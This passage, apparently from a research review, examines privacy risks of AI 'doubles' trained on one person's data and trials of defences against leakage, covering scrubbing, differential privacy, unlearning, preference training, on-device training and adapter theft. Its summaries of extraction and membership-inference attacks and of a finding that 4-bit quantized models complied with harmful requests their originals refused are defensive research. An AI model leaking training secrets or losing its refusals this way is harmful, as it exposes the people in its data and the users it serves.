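The June 2026 Straits Times report *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* describes several AI doubles in business. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal communications. He first used it to draft text in his own style, then opened it to all of Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can discuss an idea with it before bringing it to him.

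Allaire's double probably runs on a prompt, perhaps with a document search, and involves no fine-tuning. This is an inference, because the journalist, Sarah Kessler, doesn't describe the method. She writes that Allaire trained the agent, but people often use "train" for any way of giving a chatbot information. Allaire built the double with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls it a "skill", which for Claude normally means a set of written instructions and reference files that the model reads when it needs them.

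The double could disclose anything in the internal communications that Allaire gave it. For example, if they include a note to three directors about closing an office, and an employee asks which offices have a secure future, the double might answer from the note without quoting it. The main change is that messages meant for a few people now inform answers to more than 1,000 employees, who know much better than a stranger would what to ask.

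Kessler reports no such disclosure, and Allaire may have left out sensitive messages or limited what the double can use. If the double is a skill, the company can also correct a mistake by deleting the file, which would not work with a fine-tuned model.

Employees may also mistake the double's answer for a decision by the chief executive. If they get its approval for a plan that Allaire would have rejected, he has to either honour an approval he never gave or tell staff not to rely on the double. This can happen without an attacker or a leak, and it becomes more likely the more closely the double imitates him.

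### Doubles for customers

The same report describes other doubles that talk with the public. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky's double holds about 100 conversations a day. He made it with Delphi, a start-up that turns a person's content and instructions into a chatbot with their voice. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail research firm, charges $30 a month for access to a double that discusses some of the research his firm provides to larger clients.

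These cases differ from Circle's in what an attacker could gain. A double built only from published podcasts has few secrets to reveal, although an impersonator could use its voice. Buzek's double contains valuable research, and a subscriber who asked it enough questions might reconstruct reports that other clients pay much more for. The Straits Times does not report how Delphi's or Buzek's system works, so either could use fine-tuning, retrieval or both. Adam Dorrell, who runs a software company, gave his double about two million words. That is probably too much for one prompt, which suggests that the system searches the text or uses a model fine-tuned on it.

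### A son who consulted his mother's double

In the clearest example of someone using a double against its subject, a son used his mother's double to persuade her. Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who travelled often for work, built the double so that her 15-year-old could ask it for advice. He asked it how to get her to let him visit a coffee house in Chicago. It told him that she valued new experiences and suggested how to frame the request, and she agreed. Baldeo later said, "I was manipulated by my own reasoning." This account comes from Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), which retells an interview Baldeo gave to *Business Insider*.

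The double was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that its maker sets up with written instructions and uploaded files. Baldeo gave it screenshots of text conversations and documents about her beliefs and the rules of the house. Setting up a custom GPT doesn't change the model's weights, so the system used a prompt and possibly retrieval. It could have disclosed anything in the screenshots, including what other people had written to her.

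The son used his mother's double, with her permission, to predict which argument would work on her. A password would not have stopped him, because he had permission, nor would a filter for private facts, because the prediction was not a secret in the usual sense. A fraudster could do the same with a stolen double, as in the rehearsal calculation for phishing messages.

However, the case is weak evidence that the prediction made a difference. A 15-year-old already knows his mother well, and she might have agreed to the visit anyway. The double's advice was also general enough to suit many parents. A better test would have the son make several requests, half of them with the double's advice. It would also compare that advice with advice from an ordinary chatbot that knew nothing about her.

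### Data that remains after someone leaves

An organization can keep running a person's double after that person has left. Sensay, a start-up that Kessler mentions, plans to create AI versions of departing employees that companies can consult after the employees are gone. The former employee would have little control over who questions the double or what it says about past colleagues.

Services that read a customer's email also have to decide what to keep. Instinct, a personal assistant that can read messages and act on its user's behalf, sets out its rules in its *Privacy Policy* (2026), which it last revised on 26 August. The rules depend on where the data came from:

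- **Data from Google accounts.** Instinct states that it does not train AI models on emails and files it receives through Google's connection. Users can disconnect their account to stop further access. They can also request deletion of what the company has already collected, or delete their Instinct account.
- **Other data.** Instinct may use other information, which can include private messages from other services, to train its models unless the user opts out. The opt-out applies only from then on, and the company may keep using models it has already trained. It may also still train on material that it flags for a safety review.

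If a customer's messages reached Instinct other than through Google, the customer could therefore opt out while a model trained on those messages stays in use. The policy doesn't describe a separate model for each customer, so the extraction results for pooled models are the better guide to what such a model might leak. The policy also shows only what the company allows itself to do, so it isn't evidence that Instinct trained on any particular person's messages or that a model revealed them.

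### What a shortage of reported leaks means

None of these reports describes an AI double revealing a secret to an outsider, or a thief taking someone's text adapter. The closest to a documented loss is a case Chen and colleagues mention, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with fraudsters who used deepfake technology to pose as the company's chief financial officer. The case shows that impersonating one executive can be very profitable, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether the fraudsters fine-tuned a model on the officer's data.

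Single-person models could be leaking secrets without anyone noticing. An employee who learns about an office closure from one has little reason to report it, and the person the model was trained on may never read the conversation. If the secret later gets out, people will probably suspect a human source first. Companies that do discover a leak may prefer to fix it quietly.

A single confirmed leak would prove that the risk is real for that kind of system, but not how often leaks happen, because nobody knows how many doubles exist, how many questions they answer or how many leaks go unreported. News reports are also a biased sample, since journalists choose cases that are new or surprising. The coffee house story, for example, got attention because the double's advice worked.

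Operators could estimate the leak rate by checking their logs. Suppose Rachitsky's double has 3,000 conversations in a month and a reviewer finds no leaks. If leaks occur independently at a rate r per conversation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about one in 1,000. The reviewer could therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but at 100 conversations a day that still allows up to about 36 leaks a year. The estimate would apply only to ordinary visitors. Someone who deliberately tries to extract secrets may succeed far more often, and measuring that would require a test with such attackers.

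### Laws on replicas of a person

In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the British MP Onwurah describes a bill that would apply to most of these systems. She planned to present it on 9 September 2026 under the ten-minute rule, which lets an MP ask the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill after a short speech. Such bills rarely become law, and the progress of this one since then is unclear.

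The bill would ban creating a digital twin of anyone without their explicit consent. Children under 13 could not give consent, and the bill would exempt purposes such as educational research and digital twins of people who have died. The provisional definition covers any electronic representation of a person that simulates their appearance or thinking and has characteristics such as their speech, knowledge, personality or preferences.

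This definition depends on what a system does, not how it was built. It would probably cover an adapter fine-tuned on a person's emails or face, and a prompt-based double like Allaire's. Onwurah also wants it to cover profiles technology companies use to predict behaviour and target advertising. It is less clear that these fit the definition, because a list of someone's likely purchases may predict their choices without simulating their thinking.

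Banning the creation of a model of someone without their consent would let a victim act before anyone publishes an image or sends a forged message. The ban would be hard to enforce against someone who secretly trains a model at home. It would also do little to protect people who wrote to the subject. A model of Allaire might contain a colleague's private news, but only Allaire's consent would count because the model is not a twin of the colleague.

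Onwurah summarizes three laws in other places that already protect parts of a person's identity:

- **France.** The criminal code prohibits publishing someone's picture, or creating an AI deepfake that identifies them, without their consent.
- **Tennessee.** The ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. They can sell or license this right, and it passes to their heirs.
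- **Denmark.** Changes to copyright law give people rights over their face, voice and body, and platforms must act quickly on requests to remove copies.

As Onwurah describes them, these laws mainly concern how a person looks and sounds. The French and Danish rules probably would not cover a text model that copies only someone's way of writing. Tennessee's law might apply if somebody used the person's name with the text.

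In England and Wales, sharing sexually explicit deepfakes is a crime, and Hawkins and colleagues noted in May 2025 that the government also hoped to criminalise creating them. They found that most regulation at the time covered the sharing of images, not the models that produce them. Someone who uploaded an adapter of a real person, but no sexual images of them, could therefore enable thousands of other people to make such images without clearly breaking those rules.

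## Trials of defences applied during or after training

Laws may deter people from misusing a single-person model, but the subject can also limit what can be misused by removing secrets from the archive before training, training in a way that memorizes less, or changing the finished model so that it stops giving certain answers. Researchers have tested all of these defences, though rarely on one person's data. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, surveyed 180 works relevant to AI agents that serve one user over time. They found direct evidence about the agents' stored memories, but for adapters they had to rely on methods tested in other settings, such as training on many users' data.

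### Removing secrets and duplicates before training

Scrubbing software searches the training text for names, addresses and numbers, and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. A model can't memorize a door code that was removed before training. The hospital experiment, in which the model learned to write text with the names masked, suggests that scrubbing works for the details the software finds.

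Software that removes personal details will miss some of them. Suppose it catches 95% of mentions, and the subject's address appears in 40 emails. If the misses are independent, the chance of removing all 40 mentions is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The subject can do better by listing their own address, account numbers and passwords and searching the archive for each one, whereas a company with 100,000 customers can't ask each of them for such a list. The search will still miss misspellings and indirect clues, and the subject may forget to list secrets their correspondents told them.

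Placeholders can keep a scrubbed model useful. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, a system that replaces sensitive details with labelled placeholders on the user's device and keeps the real values there. It protects memories stored in the cloud, but an email assistant could use the same idea. The model would learn to write "call me on PHONE", and a program on the subject's computer would fill in the number. Someone who stole only the adapter would get the placeholder. The surrounding text may still reveal something, since a weekly appointment at CLINIC suggests an illness even without the clinic's name.

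Removing duplicates is easier than finding secrets, and it should help, because far more phone numbers leaked from repeated samples in the Enron experiment. Stripping signatures and quoted replies from an archive removes most exact copies, along with much of what other people wrote, but it leaves in facts that the subject restates in new words.

### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to identify the secrets. In ordinary training, each email produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would help the model predict that email. The training software averages the gradients of a batch of emails and changes the weights slightly in that direction. The private version, DP-SGD, adds three steps:

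1. **Cap each gradient.** If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the software shrinks it to length C, so no single email can have more than a fixed influence.
2. **Add noise.** The software adds random numbers to the sum of the capped gradients, which makes it hard to tell whether any one email contributed.
3. **Track the budget.** Each update reveals a little more about the data. A program called an accountant adds up the privacy loss and converts it into a total ε.

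Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, write the update as

ω ← ω − (η/L) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + ξ), where clip(g) = min(1, C/‖g‖) · g.

Here ω stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, L for the number of emails in the batch, gᵢ for the gradient of email i and ξ for the noise.

The noise does the most damage when the archive is small, because it has to be large enough to hide any one email, however many others there are. More emails strengthen the signal but don't require more noise. For example, an adapter like OPPU's has 4,194,304 parameters. If each update uses the whole archive and each email's gradient is capped at length C, a single update with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 3.73 × C on each parameter. Across all the parameters, the length of the noise is about 3.73 × √4,194,304 × C, or 7,640 × C.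 The sum of N capped gradients has a length of at most N × C, so the noise is larger than the signal in any archive of fewer than about 7,640 emails.

| Emails in the archive | Noise as a multiple of the strongest possible signal, ε = 1 | The same, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 51 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Spreading the budget over more updates doesn't change these ratios. With T updates, each needs √T times as much noise, which cancels the benefit of averaging the noise over T updates.

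Learning is still possible at a ratio of 15, because the noise is spread over four million directions and the useful change may lie in only a few of them, where the noise is small. But the rest of the noise still changes the weights at random and can damage abilities the base model already had. Even with adapters, private training can lower scores on standard language tests by several points, according to *DP-SelFT* (2026).

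Training fewer parameters helps a model stay accurate at a given privacy budget. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) tested a compressed adapter with about 65,600 parameters on Enron emails, and it predicted text better than ordinary LoRA at every privacy budget. By the calculation above, cutting 4.19 million parameters to 65,600 makes the noise vector eight times shorter. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to prefer small adapters, since a low rank can itself strengthen the privacy guarantee for a given amount of noise.

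### Private training with little data

*On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) found that, to match the accuracy of ordinary training, privately trained image classifiers needed about 20 to 35 times as many examples at ε = 1 and 4 to 8 times as many at ε = 8. If the same held for email, matching a Panza model trained on 150 emails would take 3,000 to 5,250 emails at ε = 1, or 600 to 1,200 at ε = 8. Some people have sent that many emails. These figures are rough, because writing in someone's style is a different task from classifying images.

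Szep and colleagues tried private training with ε = 6 on two sets of German hospital documents, one much larger than the other. The task score for the larger set measures how close a generated follow-up plan is to the real one, and the score for the smaller set measures how accurately the model extracts facts from a report.

| Training data | Untuned model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning | Share of the improvement kept |
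|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,306 discharge summaries | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.699 | 92% |
| 2,553 pathology reports | 0.289 | 0.862 | 0.551 | 46% |

The tasks differ, so dataset size may not explain the whole difference. Even the smaller set is several times larger than any of Panza's archives.

Nishikawa and colleagues trained adapters for an image model on even smaller sets, of 128 pictures. With DP-SGD, picture quality fell substantially at privacy budgets of 16 and below. They then tried a method that adds noise only once. It converts each picture into a short list of numbers, caps and averages the lists, and adds noise to the average. A second network, trained on public pictures, turns the noisy average into an adapter. With this method, picture quality hardly changed at budgets down to about 1.

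This is the most promising result for small archives, because averaging keeps what the examples have in common and mostly loses what appears in only one. But the public pictures came from the same collection as the private ones, which must have helped. An email version would need thousands of other people's archives to train the second network. The researchers leave applying the method to language for future work.

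*DP-Adam-AC* (2025) gives an email assistant fine-tuned for a particular user as an example of why private training of small local models matters, but its experiments used two synthetic data sets. None of these studies measured how private training affects an assistant trained on one person's real email. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect problems, since private fine-tuning generally needs large data sets and large batches.

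### Whether private training stops attacks

A guarantee with ε = 8 would permit almost perfect membership inference, but measured leakage is usually far lower. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open model, on Enron emails and tried to distinguish the training emails from others. The table shows the AUROC for adapters (0.5 is chance).

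| What the attacker compares the model with | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public base model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| A model fine-tuned on other emails from the same source | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

At ε = 8, a thief who has only the adapter and the base model learns very little about which emails were in the training data. A colleague who can train a comparison model on other emails from the subject may learn considerably more. Ran and colleagues called differential privacy a nearly perfect defence because the best attack scored at most 0.54 at any privacy budget from 0.1 to 10. However, the strongest comparison in that test was the base model, so the result does not show how well the defence works against an attacker like the colleague.

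Some of the scores that Marek and colleagues report at ε = 0.1 are too high to reflect leakage alone. Fully fine-tuned models scored 0.66 on the Enron emails, while the guarantee should keep the average score below about 0.53. The adapters scored 0.52, which is within that limit. The test may have picked up a difference between the two groups of emails, or the training may not have delivered the guarantee.

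These tests measured membership inference, but most people would worry more about extraction. In 2023, Lukas and colleagues found that language models trained with differential privacy still leaked about 3% of the personal identifiers in their training data, though that work used older models and pooled data. Differential privacy's guarantee weakens for repeated facts, so removing duplicates before training makes it more effective.

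*A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes another variant, selective differential privacy, which protects only the parts of each text that a rule marks as sensitive. This would let a model learn the subject's style freely while limiting what it learns about the marked details. Like scrubbing, it fails to protect any secret that the rule misses. If the subject can mark a secret themselves, such as a door code, they could delete it from the training data instead.

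Ran and colleagues found that private training also took 7 to 31 times as long as ordinary training, and concluded that it was impractical. The extra time may be acceptable for one person, since a personal adapter that normally takes 20 minutes to train would take about two to ten hours, which a home computer could do overnight. The drop in quality is the more serious objection. On news articles, the model's loss on new text (lower is better) rose from 1.098 to 1.223 at ε = 10 and to 1.969 at ε = 0.1.

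### Dropout and leaving out layers

Ran and colleagues also tested three less demanding changes to the training of Llama-2 adapters. None guarantees protection, but two made membership inference harder with little or no drawback.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to fit individual examples closely. With 95% of the units switched off, the AUROC of the best attack on the news articles fell from 0.765 to 0.611. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the earlier attacks, an attacker who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect about 11% of the training articles, down from 27%. The model's quality stayed fairly stable at 95% dropout but suffered at 99%.

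The researchers then left two of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer out of the adapter and raised the rank of the rest to keep the number of trained parameters about the same. The best attack's score fell to 0.620 on news articles, 0.628 on chatbot conversations and 0.654 on medical exam questions. Quality hardly changed on the first two but fell moderately on the exam questions, perhaps because the feed-forward layers matter for learning medical facts. If so, leaving out the two matrices might suit an email assistant that should learn the subject's tone and look up facts elsewhere.

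Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, had no noticeable effect.

Someone following Panza's recipe could add dropout and leave out those matrices in a few minutes. But the experiments didn't test extraction. They also used more examples and fewer training passes than Panza, so the same settings might protect a personal archive less. It would still be reasonable to use these settings, but not to treat them as a reason to share the adapter.

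### Four defences on the same hospital records

Most trials test one defence at a time, which makes them hard to compare. Szep and colleagues tried four on the discharge summaries:

- **Differential privacy**, with budgets from 2 to 8.
- **Unlearning.** After fine-tuning, a method called UnDial lowered the model's scores for 6,000 particular names and trained it to match the lowered scores.
- **Regularization.** The researchers applied the same penalty to names during fine-tuning, alternating it with ordinary training.
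- **Preference training.** After fine-tuning, they showed the model pairs of texts, one with personal details and one with the details masked, and trained it to prefer the masked one. The technique is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

They then gave Llama-3.2-1B the real text before each name, plus the name's first letter. The first leakage column shows the number of correct names in one attempt, including repeats. The last column shows how many different names appeared when they sampled 32 answers to each prompt.

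| Method | Task score | Correct names, one attempt | Different names, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.523 | 25 | 205 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 91 | 165 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.699 | 30 | 201 |
| Unlearning | 0.673 | 31 | 139 |
| Regularization | 0.677 | 6,841 | Not reported |
| Preference training | 0.708 | 31 | 115 |

Regularization backfired, with the 6,841 correct answers covering 142 different names, compared with 15 after ordinary fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the method's two training objectives. A model trained with this kind of defence therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it.

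The other three defences look about equally good in a single attempt. The 91 for ordinary fine-tuning came from an unusually leaky run, and the average over repeated runs was 46. That average fell to 27 with differential privacy, 29 with unlearning and 31 with preference training. The untuned model got 25 names right by guessing, so the defences removed most of the leakage that fine-tuning had added. Szep and colleagues, who don't subtract these guesses, describe the reduction as only about 40% and see substantial room for improvement.

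The methods differ more clearly over repeated attempts. The differentially private model produced about as many different names as the untuned model, while the unlearned and preference-trained models produced fewer. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from the records but, unlike the other two methods, doesn't discourage it from guessing names. Some of the advantage of unlearning and preference training may therefore come from making the model less likely to write any name, which would look like privacy even if the records were still in the weights.

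Szep and colleagues report that differential privacy did best on a looser count that accepted any name in the data set, reducing it by over 60%. Across repeated runs, the number of different names extracted fell by 75% when the attacker had only the preceding text, and by 36% when they also had the name's first letter. Some of this drop may reflect damage to the model, because the differentially private versions sometimes generated repetitive text.

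The researchers also call differential privacy unstable to train, because it often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training. But when they repeated training with different random seeds, its task score varied less than that of any other method, so the difficulty is probably in finding settings that work.

The ranking of the defences changed with Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the model Panza uses. Differential privacy no longer reduced correct names in one attempt (50, compared with 48 after ordinary fine-tuning). Preference training cut them to 3, while the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. This suggests that someone running a public AI double on a larger model should consider preference training first.

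It would need adjusting for email, though. A follow-up plan can omit names, but an assistant that avoids every name can't start a message with "Dear Cheryl". The subject would have to choose which details the model should withhold, which again means identifying the secrets. The trials also tested attackers with query access, whereas a thief with the weights could undo the defence by training the adapter further.

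### Defences for faces and artistic style

Owners of image models often want them to draw the most recognizable feature of the training data. Yao used two existing methods, DPDM and DPGM, to test whether differential privacy could stop the attack that redraws a face from an adapter. In the table, "own images" are pictures that the model draws when its owner uses the secret trigger word.

| Defence | Own images recognized as the person | Attacker's images recognized | Similarity of own images to the photographs |
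|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 0.88 |
| DPDM, ε = 10 | 96% | 74% | 0.73 |
| DPDM, ε = 2 | 91% | 3% | 0.73 |
| DPDM, ε = 0.1 | 88% | 3% | 0.75 |
| DPGM, ε = 10 | 98% | 91% | 0.91 |
| DPGM, ε = 2 | 98% | 91% | 0.92 |
| DPGM, ε = 0.1 | 97% | 71% | 0.79 |

Yao concludes that every defence that hid the face from the attacker also stopped the model from drawing the person for its owner. The similarity scores support this. Under DPDM they fell to about 0.73, a level typical of failed attacks, and sample pictures of Elon Musk no longer showed his face. But the recognition software's results conflict with Yao's conclusion. At ε = 2, the software identified the person in 91% of the owner's pictures and only 3% of the attacker's, as expected of a successful defence.

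The two measures disagree about whether the model still drew the person, so they can't both be right. The sample pictures support Yao's reading, but they show only one man. Asking people who know the faces to judge the pictures would help settle the question. An attacker who knew about the defence could train the encoder on adapters made with the same noise, which might make the attack work again.

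There is a theoretical reason to doubt that this kind of defence can succeed, because the guarantee protects one photograph and every photograph in the set shows the same face. If each of six photographs has a budget of 2, the six together have a budget of 12, and e¹² is about 163,000.

Hiding individual works while keeping the style they share is much easier. In *Differentially Private Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Noisy Aggregated Embeddings*, Peetathawatchai, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted Stable Diffusion to 158 works by one artist, with her consent, without changing the model's weights. For each work, they learned a list of numbers that acts like a new word in the prompt, then averaged the 158 lists and added noise. With so little data, DP-SGD produced no meaningful pictures. With their method, sample pictures kept the artist's style under moderate noise. When the researchers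 averaged the lists for only four randomly chosen works, traces of the style survived at ε = 0.1.

The guarantee is weaker than these budgets suggest, because the researchers set δ to one divided by the number of works. A process that published one of the 158 works at random would satisfy that condition. A much smaller δ would need more noise.

A later defence, *IDDM* (2026), protects people who want to publish pictures generated by a model of themselves. It changes the model so that the pictures reveal less about the person's identity. It assumes that the training photographs and the weights stay secret, so it isn't designed for cases where the adapter is stolen.

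### Deleting something after training

The subject may realize that the archive included a friend's medical news and want the model to forget it. Deleting the whole adapter, as in the design by Schneider and colleagues, removes that information, provided that nobody kept a copy of the adapter.

The subject can keep the assistant by deleting the email and training a new adapter from the base model. Researchers look for ways to make large models unlearn individual facts because retraining them is expensive. A personal adapter takes minutes to train, so the subject can usually retrain it instead, which is more reliable. Continuing to train the old adapter might leave the news in its weights.

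Retraining removes the news only if the rest of the archive doesn't contain it. A later reply may quote it, or the old model may have put it in a draft that the subject then sent. Old backups of the adapter still contain it. Someone with both the old and new versions could compare them and find out what the subject wanted to hide. Retraining can also expose other details, as it did in the experiments with email addresses.

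Unlearning is harder to trust. In the trial on hospital records, suppressing some names made the model less likely to give others. The researchers tested only names they hadn't made the model unlearn, so the trial doesn't show that a model can forget a chosen fact. In the *Sleeping Secrets* experiments, the model could still give about a third of the test addresses after strong unlearning. Lin and colleagues report that nobody has certified the removal of data from an agent's weights over long use. They also distinguish between an agent that no longer uses a record and one that no longer contains the record or anything derived from it.

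An owner with the weights can at least check whether the model still gives a deleted code a higher probability than random codes. A customer of a company that hosts the model usually can't run this test and has to trust the company that the code is gone.

### When the style or knowledge is the secret

Scrubbing the data and protecting each email separately are both meant to preserve patterns that recur throughout the archive. They can hide a door code while leaving the subject's greetings, jokes and habits of argument intact. A forger needs those patterns, so a model that has passed every leakage test may still be as useful for impersonation as an undefended one. Protecting the whole person with a strict privacy budget would remove the style that the model is meant to reproduce.

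A consultant's AI double has to reveal some of the consultant's research to answer questions about it, and removing the research from the model would remove what customers pay for. The consultant could instead train the model only on style and keep the research in a database that the model searches. A thief who took the adapter would then get the style without the research, though a customer could still collect the research through repeated questions.

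If the subject can use the model to produce their voice, a thief with the same weights can too, and no change to the training data or method can prevent this. Protecting the voice therefore depends on who can copy the model and who can query it.

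## On-device training and limits on access

Subjects who train a model on their own computer and never upload it keep control of both the weights and the questions put to the model. The main obstacle is memory. Nicolicioiu and colleagues report that changing every weight of Mistral-7B takes more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is far more than a home computer has.

### Training on a personal computer

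Training only adapters cut Panza's memory use to under 24 gigabytes, the capacity of a high-end gaming card. Quantization, which stores each weight of the base model in fewer bits, cut it to under 15. Training usually takes under an hour. The finished model ran on a MacBook Pro with 18 gigabytes of memory and took about six seconds to write an average email.

Panza can also train on the free tier of Google Colab, a service that lets people use graphics cards over the internet. A subject who uses Colab sends their emails to Google's computers, so the training is no longer local.

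Quantization now lets larger models fit on the same hardware. *AQLoRA* (2026) measured 19.1 gigabytes for training an ordinary adapter on a 7-billion-weight model and about 10 with the base model quantized to 4 bits. A 14-billion-weight model needed 12.4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Larger models should improve quality, but they may also increase leakage, since fine-tuning helped Furukawa and Oprea's attack most on their 14-billion-weight model. In *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026), quantization cut the memory for a small model from 16.5 to 4.2 gigabytes but lengthened training from 19 to 31 minutes and used 76% more energy.

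People may also want to train a model on one person's data at home for purposes other than email. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes adapting Whisper, a speech recognizer, to the speech of a man called Paulo. The project's developers chose Whisper's medium-sized version because a personal computer with one consumer graphics card or an Apple chip can train it.

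### Training on a phone

According to *MobileFineTuner* (2025), a typical phone in 2025 had 4 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system and apps need part of that. Even so, two groups completed entire training runs on phones in 2026. The table compares them with runs on two computers. The laptop figures come from *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), in which the model was trained on an analysis task, not on anyone's writing.

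| Device | Weights in the base model | Peak memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card (Panza) | 7 to 8 billion | Under 24 GB | Usually under an hour |
| MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip | About 2 billion active | 24.9 GB | 35 minutes |
| iPhone 17 Pro, 405 product reviews | 3 billion | 4.1 GB | 1.7 hours |
| Two OnePlus phones with an external cooler, 1.48 million tokens | 4 billion | About 9 GB | 7.8 to 9 hours |

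The iPhone figures are from Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*. The run used 47% of a battery charge, and training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before it finished. The phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up. The app had to stay open with the screen on because iOS blocked it from using the graphics processor in the background.

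Training time and energy depended almost entirely on the number of tokens, at about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules each. A subject who made five passes over 500 emails of 350 tokens each, including the instructions, would train on 875,000 tokens, which would take about 2.7 hours and 63% of a battery charge. However, Panza's base model would not fit. An 8-billion-weight model trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, but iOS shut the app down when the texts reached 512 tokens.

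Geyko and colleagues also tested how well the phone's adapters performed. On a film-tagging task, personal adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%, and those trained on a server raised it from 36.1% to 48.8%. The phone therefore seems able to match a server at learning someone's tagging habits. Server adapters trained on another user's history added only 1.2 percentage points, so most of the gain came from training on the user's own history. On three writing tasks, personal adapters changed the scores by less than one point, but the researchers ran these tasks only on a server, so they did not test whether a phone could learn someone's writing style.

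Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, trained LoRA adapters on the chip that phones already have for running AI models. On the film-tagging task, these adapters came within about one percentage point of adapters trained on a graphics card. Without a cooler, the phone had to keep pausing and averaged 27 tokens per second, so the full update would take about 15 hours. The phone can save its progress and resume, so a subject could spread the work over two nights.

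### Which attackers local training stops

| Attacker | Position when the subject trains and runs the model at home |
|---|---|
| The company that would have hosted the model | Gets no archive, adapter or log of requests |
| A thief, or malware on the device | Can copy the adapter, and often the email archive beside it |
| A stranger or colleague with questions | Shut out if only the subject uses the model, but not if it answers email or visitors |
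| The supplier of a tampered base model | Still controls the file that the subject downloads, but has to query or steal the finished model to collect anything |
| Someone imitating the subject from emails they already have | Unaffected |

On-device training completely excludes only the hosting company, and even that benefit can be smaller than it looks. The subject's email provider may already have every message. A phone or laptop with automatic backup may also send the adapter to a cloud company, which can then access the weights unless the subject encrypted the backup with a key the company doesn't hold.

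Local training also makes the subject alone responsible for security. A company that hosts models can employ people to watch for break-ins, but most subjects can't. Whether an adapter is safer at home therefore depends on whether the subject worries more about misuse by the company or theft from their own device.

### How easily a device gives up an adapter

Two reviews of AI on personal and other local devices argue that adapters are unusually attractive to thieves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, reason that an attacker who gets into a device can ignore the huge base model and take only a few megabytes of adapter. The arithmetic supports them. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, a 17-megabyte adapter like OPPU's leaves the house in seven seconds, while a full copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes almost two hours. (Panza merges its adapter into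 the base model before use, so this advantage disappears if the owner deletes the separate file.)

They also argue that the exact training text is far easier to reconstruct from an adapter than from a fully fine-tuned model, because an adapter contains only what was new in the data. They didn't measure this, and extraction experiments suggest the opposite. Rashid and colleagues extracted far fewer personal details from models trained with adapters than from fully fine-tuned ones, and Wu and colleagues found the same for images. An adapter is easier to steal, but there is little reason to think a thief could extract more from it than from a fully fine-tuned model.

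Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about portability in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, but they measured how compression affects refusals. Out of 100 harmful requests, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with two that the original model refused, and a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B complied with nine that its original refused. These counts are rough because they detected refusals by searching for words such as "sorry". The result is a reason to retest a model after quantizing it for a small device, but it doesn't show that quantization makes the model reveal personal data.

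Researchers have measured theft of models from phone apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that analyzed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of apps with on-device models didn't protect them, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did.

These rates don't apply to a personal adapter. An app's developer sends the same model to every customer, so an attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart. To steal a subject's adapter, the attacker has to get into the subject's device. But encryption has the same weakness in both cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, points out that an app has to decrypt a model to run it, so an attacker who is watching the running app can copy the model then.

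The closest real case involved OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The security firm Hudson Rock reported that malware had stolen one user's OpenClaw files, including the assistant's memory files and behavior instructions. The firm inferred from the instructions that the memory files probably contained private messages and daily logs. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the firm as saying that the malware may have been looking for ordinary secrets and "inadvertently struck gold".

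The stolen OpenClaw files were text rather than model weights, so no adapter was taken. But the theft shows that a thief could steal a personal model without knowing it exists, because malware that copies whole folders would also copy any adapter inside them. Hudson Rock predicts that criminals will write malware specifically for AI assistants.

### Training on someone else's computer

Some subjects' devices are too weak to train a good model, and some companies want to learn from many customers without collecting their data. Several methods split the work so that the party with the computing power doesn't see the text.

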